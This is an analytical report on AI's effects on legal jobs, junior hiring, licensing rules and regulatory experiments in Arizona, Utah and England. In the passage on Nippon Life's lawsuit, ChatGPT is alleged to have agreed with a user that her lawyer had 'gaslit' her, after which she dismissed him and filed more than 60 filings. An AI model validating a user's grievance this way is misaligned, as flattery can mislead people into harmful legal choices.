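We can't tell how many graduate places AI removed at MinterEllison without knowing how many graduates the firm would have hired otherwise. Its intake fell by 31 per cent. If ordinary causes such as over-hiring would have reduced it by 20 per cent, AI accounts for only about a third of the fall. Banks said that AI was part of the reason, which could mean almost any share of the fall.

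Firms also have reasons to exaggerate or play down AI's role. A firm that blames job cuts on AI makes them look planned and avoids admitting to weak demand or over-hiring. Firms that sell advice about AI, such as PwC, benefit from appearing to use it well. But a law firm that says AI lets it manage with fewer juniors may put off good applicants and prompt clients to ask for lower fees.

Employers cited AI in announcing more than 54,000 layoffs in 2025, according to Futurism. Peter Cappelli, a professor at the Wharton School, points out that some of these employers were referring to AI they only expected to introduce. Those expectations may still have caused the cuts. An employer that expects too much of AI could cut jobs it still needs. Fore gives the example of the payments company Klarna, which resumed hiring people after its AI-related job cuts lowered quality.

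### An experiment with German tax advisers

If expectations drive hiring, changing what employers believe about automation should change their plans. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) tests this with German tax advisers. The researchers wrote to more than 80,000 addresses on the official register between November 2024 and April 2025 and analysed 1,736 responses. Three-quarters of the respondents were self-employed, and the median firm had nine employees.

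Each respondent first estimated what share of the core tasks in four occupations could be automated. Brüll and colleagues then randomly assigned respondents to four groups. Respondents in one group saw only their own estimates again. Those in the other three also saw a government research institute's estimates for the two less skilled occupations, the two more skilled ones, or all four. Everyone could then revise their answers before describing their plans.

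| Occupation | Institute's estimate of automatable tasks | Respondents who began below it | Average rise in belief after seeing all four estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | 12.2 points |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | 9.3 points |

Brüll and colleagues conclude that employers underestimate automation. For tax clerks that result was almost guaranteed, because the study's own estimate was at or near 100 per cent and employers could not guess above 100. The estimates also measure what computers could do in principle, including with ordinary accounting software, and give every core task equal weight. An employer who gave a lower figure may have been thinking about what would work in practice. Some respondents said they were still hiring clerks because clients want personal explanations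 and some clients hand over a year's receipts in a shoebox.

Raising employers' beliefs by the average amount had no detectable effect on their plans to hire or dismiss staff over the next three years. It increased their expectations of revenue growth by 1.6 percentage points, profit growth by 2.6 points and wage growth by only 0.3 points. They expected the largest gain in revenue per hour from tax clerks (7.3 points) and the smallest from tax advisers (3.6 points).

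The share of firms planning further training rose by about 5 percentage points, from 76 per cent, and the share planning to adopt AI rose by 9.4 points, from 71 per cent. More respondents also expected new tasks, such as writing instructions for AI and managing legal software. Among firms that already used AI regularly, plans for both hiring and dismissals fell somewhat, which would mean lower staff turnover but not necessarily fewer staff.

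German tax firms have unusual reasons to keep their clerks. In 2023 there were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk, so a firm might struggle to replace one it dismissed. A government schedule fixes the fees for many standard services, so a firm that works faster can serve more clients at the same price. The owners keep most of the gain, as they would in a law firm that charges fixed fees. An American law firm that bills by the hour would lose revenue on each matter by working faster, and might plan differently.

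The result for hiring is also less conclusive than it looks. In the group that saw no new information, planned hiring averaged 13.6 per cent of staff, or about one person over three years at a nine-person firm. An owner who became slightly less keen to hire would probably still plan to hire one person. The same group expected to dismiss 23 per cent of its staff, which is strangely high in a country short of tax clerks. Some respondents may have included people who would leave by choice.

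Brüll and colleagues also checked whether the firms advertised jobs between April and August 2025. The information raised the share that did by an estimated 0.15 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.19 points to a rise of 0.50. They say this rules out even moderate effects. But only 1.3 per cent of the comparison group advertised a job, so the margin of error extends from about 15 per cent fewer firms advertising to nearly 40 per cent more.

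### Surveys of lawyers and clients

Lawyers expect junior work to change, though they have seen little effect on fees so far. In a survey by General Assembly, 71 per cent of law-firm leaders expected junior roles to involve different responsibilities and skills (Law360's *AI Set To Transform Junior Lawyer Roles, Survey Finds*). This result does not show whether firms plan to hire more or fewer juniors, and General Assembly has a commercial interest in it because it sells AI training.

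Best Lawyers, which publishes rankings of lawyers and firms, surveyed Australian law firms with more than ten lawyers and found that 72 per cent had seen no effect of generative AI on how they bill. Most client companies in the Association of Corporate Counsel's 2025 survey had also seen no clear savings from their lawyers' use of AI. Firms and clients have opposite interests in what the surveys show, so their agreement makes the results more believable, although the surveys cover different countries.

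How much clients spend on outside lawyers will depend partly on how much work they trust their own staff to do with AI. Factor, which sells legal services and AI training, surveyed 200 lawyers and other professionals at companies and law firms. More than 80 per cent of legal teams had broad access to AI, but fewer than a third were very confident in using it for legal work, according to Bloomberg Government's *We Trained 3,000 Lawyers in Generative AI. Here’s What We Learned* (2026). One of the article's two writers works for Factor and the other runs a firm that advises on AI strategy, so both have an interest in that finding. Still, in-house lawyers who don't trust their own use of AI would have reason to keep paying a law firm. If their confidence grows, outside spending could fall even if AI doesn't improve.

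### Up to judgement and out to other advice

Roberts and Wilkins, in their April 2026 essay for the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, expect AI to push lawyers both "up" and "out". Lawyers move up when they leave research and drafting to AI and spend their time on judgement, such as weighing a deal's financial, regulatory and reputational risks in a single recommendation. Moving out means giving advice that is not strictly legal, alongside consultants, technologists and policy experts.

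Companies wanted such combined advice before AI, because the pandemic, wars and disputes over sustainability created problems that had legal consequences but that lawyers could not solve alone. Some firms tried to provide it, including Eversheds, which set up a consulting arm and hired former Big Four partners, although one lawyer asked whether consulting was "just dumbing down". These efforts met resistance from lawyers, limits on outside investment and the difficulty of getting different professions to work together. Roberts and Wilkins think AI removes some of these obstacles, because agents can handle the volume of work and everyone can use the same software.

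But rivals already do this work. PwC was promoting legal services in 124 countries by 2012. Tracey Yurko, an in-house lawyer at the investment firm Bridgewater, assembled a "virtual law firm" that cut costs by more than half, and concluded that the Big Four had the advantage. New firms built around AI are also competing for it. Roberts and Wilkins acknowledge that "up and out" may be what people in every disrupted profession tell themselves.

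They argue that if AI does the rule-based work, the lawyers who remain will by definition do judgement work. That follows, but there may not be enough judgement work to employ today's lawyers, and AI may get better at it. The move outwards also leads into a weak market, at least in Britain, where the Big Four have been hiring fewer graduates because clients are buying less advice. A few senior partners with good access to company boards could benefit from the change while most associates do not.

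### Forecasts and their record

*Adapt, automate or step aside* (Manie and Bracher, 2026) cites a warning from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. That would require a fall of about 13 per cent a year. Graduate hiring fell by 7.5 per cent in a year at the largest American law firms, and by about 9 per cent a year at the Big Four in Britain. Both falls are slower than that, even if AI caused all of them, but job losses could still speed up within the five years as agents improve.

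Some economists expect more demand for lawyers because clients may bring matters they now ignore if the price of legal work falls. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also expects modest growth in lawyers' jobs. Laina Chan, a barrister who runs a legal AI company, says the outcome depends on how firms charge. Chan told the Australian legal magazine LSJ that firms that keep billing by the hour and relying on juniors' hours will come under pressure to employ fewer juniors. If firms move to fixed fees and serve more people, the market could grow enough to employ as many graduates as now.

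The business futurist Morris Misel told LSJ that more than 10,000 Australian legal jobs could disappear by 2036. If MinterEllison repeated its cut every year for ten years, it would hire 320 fewer graduates. About 31 firms would have to make cuts of that size to reach 10,000. Elizabeth Engelos, a law academic at Griffith University, thinks nobody can know the number, but she expects large firms to hire fewer juniors.

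Earlier forecasts have often gone wrong by treating what a machine could do as a prediction of employment. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate 44 per cent of legal tasks. The figure is an estimate of exposure and gives no date by which firms would automate anything, though people often repeat it as a forecast of job losses. American legal employment has grown in the three years since, so the figure was a poor guide to jobs over that period, but this growth does not show that the estimate was wrong. Even if those tasks filled 44 per cent of lawyers' time and AI took over all of them, total hours would stay the same if clients brought 79 per cent more matters (1 / 0.56 = 1.79).

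Exposure has some predictive value. Brüll and colleagues cite German research that found employment grew more slowly, on average, in occupations with more automatable tasks, although some highly automatable occupations still grew. They also cite a 2004 study that found early American tax software replaced some routine tax preparation, especially for well-off and educated households, while people with complex returns kept paying professionals. Forecasts of demand can fail within months, as Thomson Reuters' January 2026 forecast of falling hours did.

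In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked about a much more demanding milestone, when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting contests) expected it in 2047.

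These dates give little indication of when law firms will need fewer juniors. AI could take over most of a first-year associate's work decades before it outperforms the best trial lawyers, and a single occupation in which people still did better would delay the milestone. And the panel answered in April and May 2026, before agents' scores on Harvey's benchmark rose sharply.

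## Licences, liability and other limits on who may do the work

An agent that could do everything a first-year associate does still could not lawfully do all of it alone. In Autor and Thompson's model, automating expert work lowers pay by letting new workers into an occupation, but a licensing requirement keeps most of them out. A lawyer's fee therefore includes a return to scarce skill as well as a return to the licence, which limits who may do the work.

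Suppose a lawyer charges $500 to answer a debt collector's lawsuit, and equally capable people without a licence would charge $350 if the law let them. The licence accounts for $150 of the fee. If an AI agent then lets almost anyone produce a sound answer for $50, and lawyers cut their fee to $400, the licence accounts for $350. The lawyer earns less, and most of the fee now depends on the licensing rules staying as they are.

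Licensed lawyers still compete with one another, so if agents let each one answer three times as many lawsuits, the fee could fall towards $50 even if nobody new enters the profession. The law also lets people represent themselves, and more now do so in federal court. A licence is worth more where clients aren't allowed to do the work themselves, as with the audit of a listed company.

### Practice and ownership

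American states forbid the unauthorised practice of law, which generally means applying legal knowledge to another person's circumstances without a licence. A neighbour can explain what an eviction notice is, but might break the law by telling a tenant that a particular notice is invalid.

States have not always restricted legal work in this way. Kalish (2026) notes in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law in 1842. But in 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court had rejected a document signed by a plaintiff's unlicensed agent, reasoning that licensing protected litigants from the "unskillfulness of pretenders". In 1917, after companies began competing with lawyers for paperwork, Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services.

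The insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois for unauthorised practice of law, among other things, so the court has to consider whether a chatbot's legal drafting can break these laws. Nippon says Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim and later asked her lawyer to reopen it, but the lawyer replied that the settlement ruled this out. It says ChatGPT agreed with her that the lawyer had "gaslit" her, and that she dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings.

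OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a tool that improves access to justice, and that word-predicting software cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of Nippon's claims require. Kalish considers these positions inconsistent, but a tool can help people sue without intending anything, as a book of legal forms does. Nippon's better argument is that OpenAI is responsible for its tool even if the tool cannot intend anything. Oddly, Nippon relied on the older Illinois law against unlicensed individuals rather than the 1917 ban on corporations. OpenAI could therefore win without the court deciding whether the 1917 ban applies to chatbots.

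The second restriction is the American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.4, which most states follow. It stops lawyers from sharing fees or firm ownership with non-lawyers, so a software company cannot own a law firm. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, cite Gillian Hadfield's argument that the rule keeps small firms inefficient. In a 2017 study, lawyers were paid for only 1.6 hours of an eight-hour day because they spent so much of it finding clients, doing administration and chasing bills. At $260 an hour, that comes to $52 per hour worked, before expenses. Hadfield believes large businesses with central billing and marketing could charge clients $30 to $50 an hour.

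Agents that answer enquiries and send invoices could provide some of that saving without any change in ownership. Some large firms are also finding ways to bring in outside money. An interim report on regulatory reform, included in the Utah Supreme Court's *Full Committee Meeting* (2026), describes a proposal by McDermott Will & Schulte to move staff such as those in marketing and IT into a separate company. Outsiders can invest in such a company while lawyers still own the law firm, but this may not be practical for small firms.

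### Responsibility for what AI writes

A lawyer who files an AI's work is responsible for its mistakes. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* recounts how the large firm Pinsent Masons misled the English High Court in 2026 by relying on an AI system's search results, then reported itself to its regulator. An English tribunal has warned that lawyers who fail to supervise AI properly are likely to face the regulator. Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, describes California as one of the first American states to directly address lawyers' use of generative AI.

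These penalties preserve some demand for lawyers' time, since a lawyer who could lose their licence has to check the work. People who represent themselves have no licence at risk. One such litigant in Arizona filed a document with more than 1,000 hallucinations, and the filing is now before the state's unauthorised-practice and disciplinary committees.

The Utah committee points out that a consumer harmed by a chatbot's advice cannot use the lawyers' disciplinary system and may not win damages. It concludes that, in practice, lawyers who build AI tools for the public run a much higher risk of regulatory action than technology companies do. Licensing may therefore discourage the people best qualified to build such tools.

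### Cheap documents and expensive outcomes

Curl and colleagues argue that AI will not by default make it cheaper for clients to get the outcomes they want, even if it makes documents cheaper. They identify three bottlenecks: regulation, competition between opposing sides, and the time people need to decide cases and understand contracts.

Their main example of the regulatory bottleneck is debt collection. More than 70 per cent of defendants in American debt cases lose because they never respond. New York has a tick-box form for responding, but one option is "laches", a defence based on the plaintiff's unreasonable delay. Upsolve, a non-profit, trained volunteers to help people with the form and asked a court to confirm that this was lawful. It won an injunction, but an appeals court overturned it because the judge had applied the wrong constitutional test. LegalZoom, which sells legal documents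 online, has faced unauthorised-practice claims in at least four states since 2011.

The existing rules have not put LegalZoom out of business or prevented a sharp rise in self-representation. They seem to deter small organisations with specialised tools more than the makers of general chatbots, who can afford to fight lawsuits. As a result, people may end up using a chatbot with little information about their local court instead of a better, specialised tool.

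The second bottleneck arises because winning a dispute depends on doing better than the other side. In a standard economic model of a contest, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total work that both sides do. If work costs both sides the same, each spends

spending per side = amount at stake / 4

The formula does not include the cost of the work. Suppose the dispute is over $400,000 and each motion or letter costs $1,000. Each side buys 100 of them for $100,000 and wins half the time. If AI halves the cost, each side buys 200, spends the same $100,000 and still wins half the time, so neither client benefits. In this model, the elasticity of demand for legal work is exactly one. If all the cost is lawyers' time, they work as many hours as before.

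The historical evidence that law works this way is suggestive but weak. Large American companies' average spending on major litigation rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, even as software made documents easier to search. But these figures combine all of a company's major lawsuits, so the rise may reflect more lawsuits rather than costlier ones. Merger agreements grew from 35 pages to 88 between 1996 and 2016, but Curl and colleagues acknowledge that John Coates, a law professor, sees the extra length as a useful response to new legal risks.

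The two sides of a dispute are also often unequal. In the same model, if legal work costs a tenant nine times as much as it costs the landlord, the tenant wins 10 per cent of the time. If AI reduces the tenant's cost to three times the landlord's, the tenant wins 25 per cent of the time. Each side's spending rises from 9 to about 19 per cent of the amount at stake, so the landlord's lawyer gets more work.

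Federal court records do not yet show such a gain. In the cases that Shah and Levy examined, self-represented people won as rarely as before, although slightly more of them settled. The second bottleneck does not apply to work without an opponent, such as most wills, as Curl and colleagues accept. Judges can also limit the contest by capping the length of filings or appointing one neutral expert instead of letting each side hire its own.

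On the third bottleneck, Curl and colleagues cite Yonathan Arbel's prediction that AI will increase the volume of litigation two to five times. The total number of non-prisoner cases in the 89 federal districts was only about 4 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2019. However, case counts don't measure extra work within each case, such as Dela Torre's 60 filings.

If the number of cases does rise sharply, courts will find it hard to add enough judges. Arbel calculates that moving all American spending on civil legal aid, about $2.7 billion, to the federal courts would increase their capacity by at most 30 per cent. Some state courts have already responded to large numbers of debt cases by delegating them to assistants. Curl and colleagues want people to keep deciding cases and understanding the contracts they sign, which they present as a value judgement. If society agrees, the time of judges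 and experienced lawyers will become scarcer as documents get cheaper. Their essay also discusses the option of AI arbitration for small disputes, which could remove much of that scarcity if people accept it.

### England's AI law firms

England already lets non-lawyers own law firms and reserves only certain legal activities for licensed professionals. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses an AI system to recover small debts. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything the system produces, the firm must carry insurance, and the client must approve each step. The system may not propose case law, because language models are particularly prone to inventing it.

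Garfield can pursue claims of up to £10,000. It won a £7,000 judgment for a freelancer in June 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* (2026). The Lawyer Portal (2026) reports that the system prepared the documents, but a human barrister represented the client at the hearing. Garfield's prices are much better documented than its error rate, and one win is almost no evidence of how often it makes mistakes.

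In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second such firm, LawFairy, which works on immigration. LawFairy applies fixed rules to questions such as visa eligibility and flags cases that need human judgement (Thomas, 2026, *Future of law*). No other country had yet authorised firms of this kind. Garfield's co-founder, Philip Young, told Thomas that lawyers so rarely change its output that a human check may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". Lawyers may rarely change the output because it is good, or because they have stopped reading it carefully.

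### Arizona and Utah

Arizona and Utah relaxed their rules in different ways. Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025) compares them.

| | Arizona | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| What the reform permits | Non-lawyers may own law firms and share fees | Approved organisations may get waivers of the ownership rule, the practice rule or both |
| Authorised organisations in 2022 | 19 | 39 |
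| Authorised organisations in April 2025 | 136 | 11 |

Arizona had approved more than 150 applications for law firms with non-lawyer owners by April 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026), and the accounting firm KPMG had opened a law firm for business clients. Many of the new firms handle personal injury claims, and at least half do business in other states. In March 2026 the Arizona Supreme Court's *Amending Arizona Code of Judicial Administration Section § 7-209* (2026) required licences to serve the reform's aims, at least in part, for people in Arizona. California has banned its lawyers from sharing fees with firms owned by non-lawyers.

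Utah's numbers fell because its Supreme Court restricted eligibility to services aimed at people who lack legal help. The programme, which Utah calls a sandbox, ends in 2027 and has produced little evidence about AI working alone. Lawyers provided about four-fifths of its services, and no service ever operated without a lawyer. The Utah committee notes that AI could not handle complex legal tasks until 2025, by which time the changing rules had deterred investors.

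The two reforms also do not show that outside ownership makes legal services cheaper. The committee found that no firm with non-lawyer owners had measurably improved access to justice in Utah, and it knew of no published figures on access in Arizona.

Complaints have been rare in Utah. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) counted 76,216 services by January 2024 and 14 complaints. Nine of the complaints alleged the kinds of harm that the regulator tracks, or about one for every 8,500 services. Nobody collects equivalent data on ordinary lawyers, so it is impossible to tell whether their rate is higher or lower.

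Arizona's record is more troubling. LawNext's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026) describes accusations against more than a dozen licensed firms, including claims of illegal automated calls and a scheme that exploited car accident victims. Earlier Stanford research found formal disciplinary action against only two. Natalie Knowlton, one of the Stanford researchers, replied that she had seen no data showing that these firms harm clients more often than other law firms do. The newspaper's findings still suggest that official complaints and disciplinary records miss some of the harm.

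States can also license people to do part of a lawyer's job. Seven have done so, according to Curl and colleagues, who cite David Autor's comparison of such roles with nurse practitioners. A paralegal with a good AI agent might do well in such a role. But a new licence will do little to lower prices if few people can get it or use it, and growth in Utah's version has stalled. Utah largely limits these practitioners to standard forms, and the courts' system for supplying those forms has closed. Paralegals who responded to the committee's survey also complained of confusing guidelines and education requirements.

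### Reducing expert review in stages

Utah has gone further in medicine than in law. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

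Garfield planned a similar progression. Young intended to read every document at first and then check samples based on risk, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

The early stages can rule out frequent errors but not rare ones. If a physician finds no mistakes in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 500 prescriptions without a mistake, that upper limit is about 0.6 per cent. A bad reaction to an acne cream usually appears within weeks, whereas a flaw in a contract may stay hidden for years. A legal pilot would therefore need careful audits, because waiting for complaints would take too long.

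Staged review also changes how much expert time the work requires. Suppose an AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a week and a physician takes three minutes to check one. Checking them all takes 50 hours, but checking a sample of 50 takes two and a half. If the number of patients doubles and the sample stays at 50, the physician works no extra hours. A rule that keeps a licensed person responsible can thus protect that person's position without preserving much work for the rest of the profession.

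### Consumer protection and lawyers' incomes

Supporters of licensing argue that clients need protection because they often cannot judge legal work, even after it is done. Someone who loses a case may not know whether the lawyer was bad or the claim was weak. The accusations in Arizona and the invented cases in court filings show that the risk of bad work is real.

Licences do not always prevent lawyers from citing invented cases, since licensed lawyers have done so in their filings. Regulators can also fail to supervise the firms they license. Curl and colleagues recount that the body overseeing England's legal regulators found that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) had not acted adequately before the law firm Axiom Ince collapsed in 2023.

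Critics argue that the rules mainly protect lawyers' incomes. Some of those who sued LegalZoom were trademark lawyers, who compete with it. Lawyers and business groups also petitioned the Arizona and Utah courts to limit their reforms, despite little evidence of harm at the time. People with an income to protect may still be right about the risks. Upsolve's case is stronger evidence for the critics, because most of the people its volunteers wanted to help would otherwise have had no help.

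A fair test would compare the price and quality of the same kind of work done by lawyers, licensed paralegals and AI tools. Independent reviewers would grade the work without knowing who or what produced it. Utah audited three services and found them at least satisfactory, but had no ordinary law firms to compare them with.

Utah's committee is considering whether to exempt some AI tools from the practice rules if they tell users they are not lawyers and may be wrong. The Utah Supreme Court's *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the court seemed interested in March and that the committee was still discussing its draft report in September. Colorado has been more cautious, leaving its rules unchanged but adopting a policy of not prosecuting over such tools. Under an exemption, lawyers would lose most of the licence premium on simple paperwork, such as an answer to a debt claim.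 They would keep the premium for court appearances, at least until a state also relaxes the rules on who may appear.
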